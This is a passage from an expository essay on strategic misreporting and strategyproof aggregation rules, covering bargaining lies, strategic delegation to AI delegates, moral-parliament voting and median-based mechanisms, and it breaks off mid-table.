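The direction of the lie can also change if the parties haggle instead of sending reports to a rule. Osborne (1985), in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, analyses a game in which each side waits for the other to give in, without full information about the other. A party may then want to act more risk-averse than it is. The dominant strategy that Crawford and Varian found may therefore not hold for AI agents that negotiate for their users.

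### Several goods

With several goods, a party can also lie about which goods it wants. If nobody knows the others' rankings of bundles, no report is dominant, but some equilibria have good outcomes. Sobel showed in 1981 that these include the outcomes of an equal-budget market.

Suppose the two parties divide one unit of computing time, $c$, and one unit of storage, $s$. Their true utilities are

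$$u_1 = \sqrt{c^{2/3}s^{1/3}}, \qquad u_2 = c^{1/3}s^{2/3}$$

The first party cares more about computing time and is risk-averse, while the second cares more about storage. Suppose both claim utility $c + s$, as if the two goods were interchangeable.

| | First party: time, storage | Second party: time, storage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Both report $c + s$ | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |

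According to the parties' reports, the goods are worth 2 in total and each party should get goods worth 1. Many divisions give each party goods worth 1, so the game lets the parties choose among them, and they name the one in the table. They would also buy the same goods in a market with equal budgets and equal prices.

Neither party can improve on this division by changing its report. The Nash solution guarantees the second party half of its reported utility, which here means goods worth at least 1 at its claimed rates. The first party can therefore get goods worth at most 1. These are the same bundles it could buy in the market, and it already has its favourite among them. The same reasoning applies to the second party. The division is efficient under the parties' true preferences, and neither would rather have the other's share. Under honest reports, however, the second party gets at least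 as much of both goods as the first, so the first has reason to envy it.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) extends the argument to any number of parties who start with goods of their own. It holds for any rule that is efficient according to the reports and leaves everyone at least as well off as their fallback. Every outcome of a constrained market, in which nobody can ask for more of a good than exists, can be reached in an equilibrium where the parties report linear utilities. If the parties start with equal shares, this constrained market is the market from equal division.

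Conversely, every equilibrium with linear reports is a market outcome when there are two parties. With more than two, Kıbrıs proves this for people who always prefer having some of every good to having none of one. A designer could therefore accept only linear reports, in effect asking each party for the rates at which it would exchange one good for another. This guarantees good equilibria, but it doesn't ensure that the parties will find one, because the rates they claim have to match the prices of a market that doesn't exist.

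### When lying ends badly

Equilibria with non-linear reports may not be market outcomes, and Kıbrıs notes that they may not even be efficient. The argument also assumes that everyone lies as well as they can. However, *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) finds that one party can manipulate the Nash solution and still leave the outcome efficient by the true preferences. The paper finds a risk of inefficiency in a different kind of method, in which one party picks its favourite among the outcomes that the other claims are exactly as good as the status quo. The other party's best lie about those outcomes may lead to a choice that could be changed to benefit both.

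Goods that everyone shares cause further trouble. Suppose each of two parties has half a unit of computing budget, and each unit of budget can be turned into one unit of a common dataset. A unit of data is worth 0.8 units of budget to each party, or 1.6 in total, so they should produce it. If both claim to value it at only 0.1, the rule produces nothing. Neither party can fix this alone, because the rule never makes the other contribute more than its claimed 0.1 per unit, and the first would have to contribute 0.9 for something worth 0.8 to it. Producing no data is therefore an equilibrium. Kıbrıs can rule out such failures if each party strictly prefers having some budget and some data to having only one of them, because each would then give up even a large amount of budget for the first bit of data.

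Simplifying the reports doesn't prevent misreporting either. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) studies how to assign items to people who value each item at either 0 or 1. The Nash solution still isn't strategyproof in this setting, because people can lie about which items they want even though they have no middle values to misstate. Kıbrıs also warns that when a system settles several matters between the same parties, bargaining over all of them at once may change the results dramatically.

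### Lying about the fallback

Return to the single budget and suppose that both parties are truly risk-neutral. If the first claims that it could get $d_1$ without an agreement, and the second claims $d_2$, the Nash solution maximizes $(x - d_1)(1 - x - d_2)$, which gives

$$x = \frac{1 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

If both parties report their true fallbacks of 0, each gets half. If the first party instead claims a fallback of 0.2, the product becomes $(x - 0.2)(1 - x)$ and that party's share rises to 0.6. This product has the same form as the one for the party that exaggerated its fear of a data leak.

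Overstating a fallback can gain a party more than hiding risk aversion. If reported utilities are concave, no claim about risk gets a party more than half against someone who claims to be risk-neutral. But a party that claims a fallback of 0.9 gets 0.95 if the other claims 0. The only limit is that the talks fail if the two claimed fallbacks add up to more than 1, because no division then satisfies both parties. Each party's best claim is whatever the other leaves over, so any two claims that add up to exactly 1 are an equilibrium, as long as neither is below the party's true fallback. The outcome then depends on who makes the larger demand first.

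With more than two stakeholders, the lie can also reduce total welfare. In the running example, S1 can claim that failing to agree is worth 0.5 to it instead of 0. The Nash solution then chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. S1's true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.73, but S2's falls from 0.7 to 0.47 and S3's from 1 to 0.93, so the total drops from 2.3 to 2.13.

A party can also change what would actually happen if talks fail. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a 1953 game by Nash in which two players choose what they will do if they disagree, and the Nash solution then uses those choices as its disagreement point. Because the formula contains $d_1 - d_2$, lowering the other party's fallback helps a party as much as raising its own by the same amount. If the first party can commit itself to blocking a shared network after a breakdown, which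 would lose it 0.1 and the second party 0.3, it gets 0.6 without lying. The paper notes that a player can end up worse off under this solution than in an equilibrium where the players act independently. A designer who accepts threats as fallbacks may therefore harm some people by including them in the bargain.

Even an honest revision of the fallback, or disagreement point, can favour one side. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which one party gains on average when the disagreement point moves a short distance in a random direction. That party would want the disagreement point re-estimated even if it had no idea what the new estimate would be.

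### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also doesn't depend on the units of utility. A party's maximum gain is the most it could get above its fallback without leaving any other party below its own fallback. The solution gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For two parties with utilities $\sqrt{x}$ and $1-x$, Kıbrıs calculates that the risk-averse party gets a share of 0.38, compared with 0.33 under the Nash solution.

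Risk aversion therefore reduces a party's share by less, but the same lie, claiming to be risk-neutral, still works. The rule chooses the $x$ at which the two reported utilities, each on a 0-to-1 scale, are equal, so the first party gains by reporting lower utility for every share short of the whole. The lowest concave function from 0 to 1 is again the straight line, which represents risk neutrality. If both parties claim to be risk-neutral, they split the budget equally, and a false fallback of 0.2 raises the first party's share to 0.6, as under the Nash solution.

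Under the Nash rule, adding an option that isn't chosen can't change the outcome if the fallback stays the same. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, an unchosen option can still help a party by raising the highest payoff it could hope for, so each party has a reason to propose deals that are very good for it and barely acceptable to everyone else. Adding S2's policy D, which was disastrous for S1 and S3, wouldn't change the outcome under either rule because it leaves those two parties below their fallbacks.

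### What an auditor should verify

An auditor should probably start with the fallbacks, since lies about them can be large and evidence is often available. A party that claims it could get a fifth of the budget elsewhere should be able to show a contract, a price quotation or records of what it ran before joining. The check doesn't have to be perfect. In the two-party example, a party that can overstate its fallback by at most 0.02 gains at most 0.01 of the budget. (An auditor has no such records for bargaining among moral theories.)

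The designer can also set the fallback instead of asking for it, for example by starting everyone with an equal share. False claims about fallbacks then have no effect, but a party with a better alternative may leave. Threats need a separate rule, such as counting only what a party could do for itself and ignoring the damage it could do to others.

Risk attitudes are harder to verify and, for a single divisible good, may not be worth the trouble. If the designer does want to use them, the auditor should look at choices that involve a chance of getting nothing, as Rausser and Simon's result implies. For instance, suppose the first party can take either a third of the budget for certain or a 70% chance of half. With utility $\sqrt{x}$, the certain share is worth 0.58 and the gamble 0.49, so it should take the certain share. A risk-neutral party should gamble, because its expected share is 0.35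 rather than 0.33. The auditor should state the odds, since a risk-averse person who feels lucky can choose like a risk-neutral one. Choices made before anyone knew about the bargaining rule are the best evidence. If the parties know that their answers will determine their shares, they can misreport on the test too.

Past agreements can help an auditor check claims about risk attitudes and fallbacks, but a single agreement reveals little. *Learning From a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2011) studies what the outcomes of Nash bargaining can reveal, allowing for circumstances that affect the parties' preferences over shares, the status quo, or both. If the first party gets a share $x = 0.6$, it may have a fallback of 0.2, or neither party may have a fallback and the other may be risk-averse, with utility $(1-x)^{2/3}$. A change in the price of outside computing helps to separate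 the two explanations, because it affects what a party could get elsewhere without changing its attitude to risk. If that price doubles and a party still claims the same fallback, the auditor should ask how the party would pay for it.

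## Handling parties that change their preferences instead of lying

An auditor who could check every report against a party's true preferences would stop parties from lying, but if some preferences bring more influence than others, parties could still gain by acquiring those preferences. People can probably do this only slowly, for instance by dwelling on everything they dislike about a compromise until they can't stand it. Some political outrage may develop this way. A party that acts through software can do it more easily by retraining the software.

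### A delegate that reports honestly

Suppose that S1 sends an AI delegate in its place, and trains the delegate to value policy A at 1 and both B and C at 0. The system uses range normalization, inspects the delegate and confirms that its report is true. With S2 and S3 unchanged, A now beats B, exactly as if S1 had lied. Whether the group has lost anything depends on whose preferences count:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
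|---|---|---|---|
| Total using S1's own preferences | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Total using the delegate's preferences | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

By S1's own preferences the group has lost 0.5. By the delegate's, A really is the best policy.

The choice seems easy when S1 uses a delegate. S1 still exists and still finds B tolerable, so the system should count S1's preferences and treat the delegate as a messenger. The choice is much harder if S1 changes itself, because nobody is left who values B at 0.6, and choosing B would really leave S1 with nothing. If the designer uses the old preferences, the system overrules an actual party for the sake of one that no longer exists, but using the new preferences rewards the change.

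Changing preferences has a drawback that lying doesn't, because the party goes on acting on the new preferences. S1's delegate would give up B for a 1% chance of A and a 99% chance of C. S1 values B at 0.6 and that gamble at 0.01, so S1 would be unwise to let the delegate decide anything else. Under variance normalization, S1 can make A win only by ranking B below C, its worst policy, so it would need a delegate that really prefers C to B.

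### Strategic delegation

Economists call this strategic delegation and have studied it mainly in firms. An owner may earn more by handing decisions to a manager who wants something other than profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyse owners who write incentive contracts for their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than the output adds to profit.

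To see why, take two firms that sell the same product. Each earns a margin of $12 - q_1 - q_2$ per unit, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the amounts they produce. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose the first firm's owner promises its manager a bonus of 3 per unit and cuts the manager's salary to match, which changes the manager's incentives without changing their total pay. The first manager produces 6 units. The second firm, which knows about the bonus, cuts back to 3. The margin falls to 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the second earns 9.

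If both owners do this, the best bonus for each is 2.4 per unit. Both firms then produce 4.8 units and earn about 11.5, so the owners would have been better off if neither had been able to change what its manager wants. (Their customers benefit from the lower price.)

The bonus works only because the other firm knows about it. If the second firm believed the first manager was still maximizing profit, it would keep producing 4 units. The first manager would then produce 5.5, and the first firm would earn 13.75, less than the 16 it earned without a bonus. Which distortion helps also depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms set prices for somewhat different products, owners reward managers for less than the true marginal profit. Uncertainty about costs makes owners deviate less from profit maximization.

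Preferences can also change without anyone planning it, if people whose preferences help them succeed become more common. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, model people who meet at random and play a two-person game. They act on their preferences, but their success depends on objective payoffs that may differ from what they want. A stable outcome has to be efficient if people can see each other's preferences, and has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the objective payoffs if they can't.

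Suppose two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a population of defectors, newcomers who prefer to cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else get 3 from one another and 1 from the rest, so they spread. But they have to be able to recognize each other, because if preferences are invisible, wanting to cooperate only lowers a person's payoff.

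An AI system that verifies preferences provides this visibility itself. S2 and S3 do not need to know that S1 has a new delegate, or respond to it, because the aggregation rule adjusts the outcome automatically. Verification therefore stops S1 from lying, but it also guarantees that S1 benefits from a real change of preferences.

### The penalty on altruists

A rule that rewards some preferences penalizes others, and one candidate for a penalty is concern for other people. Let $p$ measure how well P's own affairs go and $q$ how well Q's go, on a common scale, and suppose that a group of two acts on the average of its members' utility functions. If both members are selfish, it maximizes $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q$. If P already cares equally about both of them, the average becomes

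$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q\right) + \tfrac12 q = \tfrac14 p + \tfrac34 q$$

P's affairs now count for half as much as before. The same thing happens in a coalition that takes a fresh average of all its members whenever someone joins, and whose members then adopt the average as their own preferences. Anyone who came to care about the coalition before joining has already given up part of their influence, and the new average dilutes what is left. (Giving each newcomer half the total weight would be worse, because everyone would want to join last.)

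The loss is smaller when people care mostly about themselves, but it doesn't vanish. Suppose each person's utility is their personal utility $p_i$ plus $c_i$ times the sum of everyone else's utility:

$$U_i = p_i + c_i\sum_{j \ne i} U_j$$

If $T$ is the sum of all the utilities, then $U_i = (p_i + c_iT)/(1 + c_i)$. Adding these up shows that $T$ weights each person's own affairs in proportion to $1/(1+c_i)$. Suppose four of five siblings have $c = 0.1$ and the fifth, who cares more about the others, has $c = 0.2$. The fifth sibling's own affairs then get about 8% less weight than each of the others'. If the system first rescales every sibling's function so that its weights add up to the same total, the gap grows to about 20%.

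People who work on AI alignment disagree about whether this is a fault. One side compares utilitarianism to a coalition that everyone has reason to join, and argues that such a coalition shouldn't treat its most generous members worst. On this view, the selfish sibling is the one with undue influence, since the others keep helping and get little in return. This side also argues that the rules should be fair to people as they were before they chose to become altruistic.

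The other side thinks the result is correct. People who care about others are already partly satisfied when those others do well, so a group that wants to satisfy preferences needs to do less for them directly. It may make sense to reward someone who takes up altruism as a strategy, but not someone who simply values other people's good. On this view, any bad incentives are a problem for how people choose their actions, and the designer shouldn't correct the incentives by misdescribing what people want.

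The case of P and Q gives some support to the critics. Suppose one policy gives P 1 and Q nothing, and another gives P nothing and Q 0.6. P, who cares equally about both, prefers the first policy by 0.5 to 0.3, but the group chooses the second by 0.45 to 0.25. If P pretended to be selfish, the group would maximize $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q$, which is what P wants. So P loses by both altruistic and selfish standards, and can get equal treatment only by hiding its altruism.

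One remedy is to limit people's concern for others to those others' personal affairs. The siblings would then all give the caring one the same weight as anyone else, but the caring sibling's total weight would still be 1.4, against 1.5 for each of the rest. To weight everyone equally, the system has to ignore concern for others altogether and add up only the $p_i$. Somebody then has to decide which preferences are personal, and a parent who cares mainly about a child's future might reasonably object to the answer.

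### The moral parliament

The parties to a decision can also be parts of a single agent. A person or an AI system may have to act while unsure which moral theory is right. One approach treats each theory as a subagent with its own utility function. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it, or how likely the agent thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide.

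In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. The most credible theory recommends pork pie. Linguine with clams is permissible under theories with a combined credence of 50%, more than any other dish. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which few delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose.

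They favour proportional chances voting, under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Without negotiation this is random dictatorship, so delegates vote honestly but never compromise. Negotiation is meant to make compromise possible. If S1, S2 and S3 stood for three equally credible theories, their delegates could agree to vote for B, which they all prefer to the lottery.

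The agreement would have to be binding, because S1 gains by breaking it. If S2 and S3 keep their promise and S1 votes for A, S1 expects $\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 0.6 = 0.73$ instead of 0.6. Negotiation also gives delegates another chance to lie. S1 could pretend to prefer the lottery by claiming that B is worth only 0.4 to it, then demand something better than B before agreeing.

A lottery can also pick an option that almost everyone considers terrible. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives the example of an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at random before every action, it has a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within a thousand actions. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide, then choosing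 the option with the most votes.

Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would see through this, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do. They suggest in a footnote that the incentive to misrepresent preferences could also be handled by stipulation. A theory such as utilitarianism is not an agent and can't plan or lie, so a philosopher who imagines the debate can simply imagine honest delegates.

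That is a good answer for someone reflecting alone. It doesn't help when the delegates are real stakeholders, or when people with an interest in the result describe the theories or set the credences. It also fails if the designer trains software to win votes for each theory.

### Training theories to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman did train such software. They used reinforcement learning, which improves an agent's behaviour by rewarding it, in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit people unless someone diverts it. In what they call Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which spends a fixed budget on votes for or against each action. The training rewards each network for outcomes that its theory ranks highly. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to the Nash bargaining solution.)

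The networks learned to vote tactically without being told to. In the classic trolley problem, the agent can let the trolley hit $X$ people or divert it so that it hits one. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. Both networks used their whole voting budget, so the theory with the higher credence determined the outcome, whether $X$ was close to 1 or close to 10. When the same budget had to cover two trolley problems, and the number of lives in the second was still unknown, the networks saved some votes if the first was minor.

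A second case offers a compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing:

| | Push the man | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −$X$ |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent pushed the man or did nothing, and almost never diverted the trolley. It occasionally diverted the trolley when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without information about which theory they were up against. So the lack of compromise came partly from the networks' access to that information, which also makes burying a rival advantageous under variance normalization.

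An alternative, variance voting, calculates the votes instead of letting the networks choose them. It estimates how good each action would be according to each theory, scales each theory's scores to equal variance, and weights them by credence. If $X$ is 10 and both theories have 50% credence, treating the case as a single choice gives 0.49 for diverting, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing. In the experiments, variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. It also responded to the number of lives at risk, because it averages the variance over all the situations the agent may meet instead of rescaling each one separately.

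The calculation has to account for who will control later decisions. In another case, the agent can push the man only after lying to a guard. A standard learning method estimated the value of lying under the utilitarian theory as if the agent would then push him. This inflated the vote for lying, and in many runs the agent lied and then left the man alone, which is worse than doing nothing under one theory and no better under the other. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by estimating what the agent would do next, given all the theories' votes.

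An irrelevant option still distorts the result, as policy D did in the running example. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic case, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but adding it often made the agent stop diverting the trolley. With $X$ at 10 in a single decision, the utilitarian theory needs more than 50% credence to win without the doomsday action and more than 77% with it. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but this fix would fail if the agent gave even slight credence to a theory that favours doomsday.

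Requiring honest votes also doesn't settle who writes the theories' reward functions. Suppose the utilitarian theory has 55% credence and $X$ is 10. With the values in the table, the agent diverts the trolley. If the person who writes the utilitarian reward function gives diverting a value of −9 instead of −2, the agent pushes the man. The votes still match the reward function perfectly, so this is the same problem as S1's delegate.

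### Baselines that parties can influence

Scaling utility functions differently might reduce what a party can gain by altering its preferences. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which draws on work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, compares five normalization methods, including range and variance normalization. Under each of them, a party can gain by presenting a utility function other than its own, and none of the five was best in every respect.

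Armstrong liked mean-max best. This is Sepielli's scale, which gives every party the same distance between its average option and its best. That distance is what a party would gain by taking over from an agent that acts at random, and *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets it as the most the party would pay to do so. (Range normalization corresponds to what the party would pay to take over from its worst enemy, which Armstrong suspects leaves the method open to extortion.) But mean-max amplifies the preferences of a party that seems to have little to gain. If S1 reports (1, 0, 0.7), overrating its worst policy, its average score moves closer to its best and the system scales up all its scores. A then wins with 4.31 against 4.12 for B and 3.92 for C. A delegate that truly had those preferences would get the same result.

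Mean-max also depends on how one counts options, since two copies of a policy are twice as likely to come up at random. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong therefore replaces the random agent with a random dictator, which picks one of the utility functions by lot and does what is best for it. Each function is divided by

$$\text{its value under its own best policy} \;-\; \text{its value under the random dictator}$$

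Copies no longer matter, and neither does a disaster like D, because no dictator would choose it. S1's lie still works, because each policy in the running example is one stakeholder's favourite, so the random dictator chooses exactly as a random agent would. Stakeholders can gain by lying when a scale is based on random dictatorship, even though they cannot under random dictatorship itself.

This scale also gives majorities an advantage beyond their higher credence. Suppose two utility functions want opposite things and have credences of 90% and 10%. The random dictator already gives the first 90% of what it wants, so its remaining gain is small, and the system multiplies that function by 10 and the second by only 1.1. After weighting by credence, the first counts 81 times as much as the second instead of 9 times. Among real stakeholders, this would reward people for adopting the preferences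 of a large group.

A commenter on the proposal noticed a further danger if each party can choose which policy it submits to the random dictator. A party might submit one that is slightly worse for itself and ruinous for the others. If S2 submits a policy that it values at 0 and the other two value at −19, the distance from baseline to best grows from about 0.4 to almost 7 for S1 and S3, so their preferences get almost no weight. S2's own distance grows only from 0.43 to 0.77. C then wins with 1.30 against 1.15 for B. Nobody carries out the ruinous policy, because the random dictator only sets the scale. Two parties could also agree to submit the same harmful policy. A designer who uses this scale should therefore compute each party's best policy instead of asking for it.

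### Countermeasures and their costs

The most direct defence is to use the preferences that parties had at an early date, before they knew the rule or the options. A delegate that S1 trains after that date has no effect. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If S1 learns that B would expose its customers' data, its value for B may honestly drop to 0, but the system will still use 0.6. Parties that didn't exist at the early date have no earlier preferences to use. And if the designer announces the date in advance, parties will make their changes before it. A milder version is to accept changes only after a delay. This makes it useless to retrain a delegate for a decision next week, but it also delays honest changes.

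Another possibility is to use idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Alignment researchers call one version of this coherent extrapolated volition. Ideally, it wouldn't matter when an altruist joined the group or what a party had trained itself to want last month, since the idealized preferences would mostly be the same. But nobody can observe these preferences. Whoever designs the method of idealization gains great power over the result, and the stakeholders can no longer correct a mistake by pointing to what they actually want.

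A designer can also limit weight by origin, so that a delegate, its copies and its successors together count for no more than the party that created them. Some voting formulas undermine this limit by giving a party more votes when it splits. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a quadratic scheme in which each theory's budget is proportional to its credence, so its votes are the square root of that credence. A utilitarian theory with 60% credence gets 0.77 votes and beats a deontological theory with 40%, which gets 0.63. If someone splits the deontological theory into two versions with 20% each, they get 0.45 votes apiece, or 0.89 together, and win. Giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards removes the advantage of splitting.

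Such limits stop S1 from sending ten delegates, but they allow one with extreme preferences. To deal with that delegate, the system has to ask S1 what S1 wants, and S1 can lie.

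## Choosing safeguards that need no payments

Whether S1 can gain by lying depends on what it could have got by sending some other report. In the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, S2's menu was the set of options that S2 could make win while S1's report stayed the same. Every person has such a menu under every aggregation rule. In the notation used earlier to define strategyproofness, person $i$'s menu is

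$$M_i(r_{-i}) = \{\,f(r_i, r_{-i}) : r_i \text{ is any report that } i \text{ may send}\,\}$$

A rule is strategyproof exactly when reporting honestly always gets each person their favourite item on this menu. Lying then can't get them anything better, because every lie also leads to an item on the menu. If an honest report ever gets someone a worse item, they can gain by lying, using the report that leads to their favourite.

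### The menu test

A designer can use this as a test of any proposed rule:

1. Pick one person and hold everyone else's reports fixed.
2. List the outcomes that this person could bring about by changing their own report.
3. Check whether the honest report leads to the one they like best.

A rule that fails for even one person and one set of reports isn't strategyproof. The sum of range-normalized utilities fails in the running example. S2's and S3's honest scores add up to 0.8 for A, 1.7 for B and 1.0 for C. B wins if S1 reports honestly, but S1 can make A win by reporting (1, 0, 0) or C win by reporting (0, 0, 1). All three policies are therefore on S1's menu, and honesty gives S1 B even though S1 likes A best. Random dictatorship passes because S1's report only changes which option S1 gets if the draw picks S1.

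A designer can automate the search for lies that benefit a user by replacing that user's report with many alternatives and recording the results. This takes little computation for a voting rule, but a lot if each alternative requires retraining a model. If the search finds no such lie, one may still exist.

Most rules that prevent people from gaining by misreporting, whatever their preferences, are unattractive. Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, used menus to prove that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds with infinitely many options even if preferences vary smoothly, so that nearly identical options are nearly equally good. A useful safeguard therefore needs a stronger assumption about what people want, or a change in the decision itself.

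A designer may also have to put wasteful options on the menu to get people to report honestly. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) describes two people dividing food and sports equipment. One of them has either an intense desire for both, especially the equipment, or a mild desire, mainly for food. The best division would give this person nearly everything if the desire is intense and very little if it is mild, so the person would always claim that it is intense. To prevent this, the designer has to make the large share less tempting to someone with a mild desire, and the least wasteful way is to take out more of the food. A person with the intense desire then gets too little food for the amount of equipment, and both people would gain by trading afterwards. But if they were free to trade, a person with a mild desire would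 foresee it and no longer have a reason to be honest. The designer therefore has to forbid the trade, even though both people can see that the division is wasteful.

### The median on a single scale

Suppose the system has to choose a position between 0 and 10, such as how cautious a chatbot should be, and three users like 2, 5 and 9 best. The mean is 5.33. If the third user reports 10 instead of 9, the mean rises to 5.67, which is closer to what that user wants. The median is 5 with either report.

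With the other reports at 2 and 5, the third user can move the mean anywhere from 2.33 to 5.67, but an honest report of 9 doesn't produce the best point in that range. The user can move the median anywhere from 2 to 5, and reporting 9 produces 5, the closest available point. Under the median, honesty gives every user the best available result if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite position and likes positions less the further they lie from it in either direction. A person may still dislike a move in one direction more than an equal move in the other.

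If we place the policies in the order A, B, C, all three stakeholders in the running example have single-peaked preferences, and the median favourite is B. S1's menu contains only B and C, so none of S1's earlier lies can make A win.

The economist Hervé Moulin described all the rules of this kind in a 1980 theorem. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, recommends the theorem for designing voting rules. It covers rules that ask people only for their favourite positions, treat everyone alike, and never pick a position that everyone would want to move in the same direction. With $n$ people, the strategyproof rules are the medians of their reports and $n-1$ fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance. For example, if three users report 2, 5 and 9 and the designer places both fixed ballots at 3, the median is 3. The chatbot's caution then stays at 3 unless all three users want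 it higher or all three want it lower. A designer can therefore use fixed ballots to build in a default without giving anyone a reason to lie.

The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If everyone loses the same amount for each step away from their favourite, the median still maximizes social welfare. The distances from 2, 5 and 9 add up to 7 at the median, compared with 7.33 at the mean. But if the third user loses three times as much per step as the others, position 9 would be best, with a total loss of 11 against 15 at the median. A rule that relied on people's own reports of how much each step mattered to them would give everyone a reason to overstate it.

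Some preferences aren't single-peaked. One user might want the chatbot either to answer medical questions fully, at 10, or to refuse them, at 0, because half an answer is misleading. If the other two users report 1 and 6, this user gets 6 by honestly reporting 10, but can get 1, which they prefer, by reporting 0. A designer can look for such users beforehand by asking people to rank a few positions. Anyone who ranks the middle of three positions last doesn't have single-peaked preferences.

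### Several scales at once

When options vary on two or more scales, they have no natural order. A system can instead take the median on each scale separately, but a person's preferences on one scale may depend on the result on another.

Suppose a chatbot sets how much detail it gives about medicines, and how strong its warnings are, by taking the median of three users' reports on each. The first user's ideal is 9 for both, but if the warnings are weak, this user prefers a detail level of 2. The other two users report 1 and 8 for detail, and both report 2 for warnings. The warnings will therefore be 2 whatever the first user reports, but this user can get any detail level from 1 to 8. Reporting 2 for detail would give the user the preferred level of 2, while honestly reporting 9 would give 8.

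Even if people care only about the straight-line distance from their ideal point, the choice of scales affects the outcome. Suppose three users have ideal points (0, 4), (4, 0) and (10, 10). Taking the median of each setting gives (4, 4). If the designer instead asks for the sum of the two settings and the difference between them, the median sum is 4 and the median difference is 0, which gives (2, 2). Both procedures are strategyproof, so nobody gains by lying about their ideal point. However, users still have a reason to argue about which two questions the system should ask.

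The separate medians may also form an impossible combination. Suppose three projects share a budget of 10, and each of three users wants to give 5 to each project in a different pair. The median for every project is 5, so the total is 15. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) show that, for a suitable multidimensional form of single-peaked preferences, strategyproof rules are still generalized medians when some combinations are unavailable, but they must also satisfy the intersection property. A designer who scales the amounts down to fit the budget should rerun the menu test on the complete procedure.

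### Voting issue by issue

Many design questions, such as whether an assistant should remember past conversations, have only two answers. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, so a designer might divide a large decision into yes-or-no questions and hold a vote on each.

*Aggregation* calls the general form voting by committees. For each feature, the designer lists in advance which groups of supporters are large enough to adopt it. A simple majority might be enough for a cosmetic feature and two thirds for a risky one. Each person then names their favourite set of features, and the system adopts each feature whose supporters form one of the listed groups.

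Voting by committees is strategyproof if everyone's preferences are separable, meaning that whether someone wants to add a feature doesn't depend on which others the system has. If every set of features can also win, no other kind of rule is strategyproof. So a designer who wants full strategyproofness under these conditions can't let a strong preference on one feature make up for a weak one on another.

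Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can hurt everyone. Suppose three users vote on three features, and each user would gain 5 from a different feature and lose 2 from each of the other two. If they vote honestly, every feature fails by two votes to one, and everyone gets 0. Adopting all three would give everyone 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. The users could reach this result by agreeing to vote yes on everything. No single user could gain by breaking the agreement, because each feature would still pass by two votes to one. Strategyproofness rules out profitable lies by one person acting alone, but it doesn't rule out joint lies like this one, which helps all three users.

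Separability often fails for the qualities that developers want in a language model. As *Aggregation* points out, a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, so people can't judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently. Or suppose someone wants an assistant to send emails by itself, but only if it asks for confirmation. That person can't vote sensibly on sending emails without guessing how the vote on confirmation will go. The designer could merge the two questions into one with four possible answers, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again when a question has more than two possible answers.

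### Linking many decisions

If the same people face many decisions, the system can learn which ones matter most to them by limiting how many strong claims each person can make. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) describes a method that gives each person a quota for every kind of report, matched to how often people really have that kind of preference.

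In their leading example, two people face a series of yes-or-no decisions. On each decision, each person's value for yes over no is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The designer wants yes if the two values sum to more than 0, no if they sum to less, and a coin toss if they sum to 0. If there were only one decision, both people would announce 2 or −2, so the rule would become a vote with ties settled by a coin toss. The quota requires each person to announce each of the four values on a quarter of the decisions.

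To see why this discourages exaggeration, suppose the other person's announcement on any decision is equally likely to be any of the four values:

| Announcement | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
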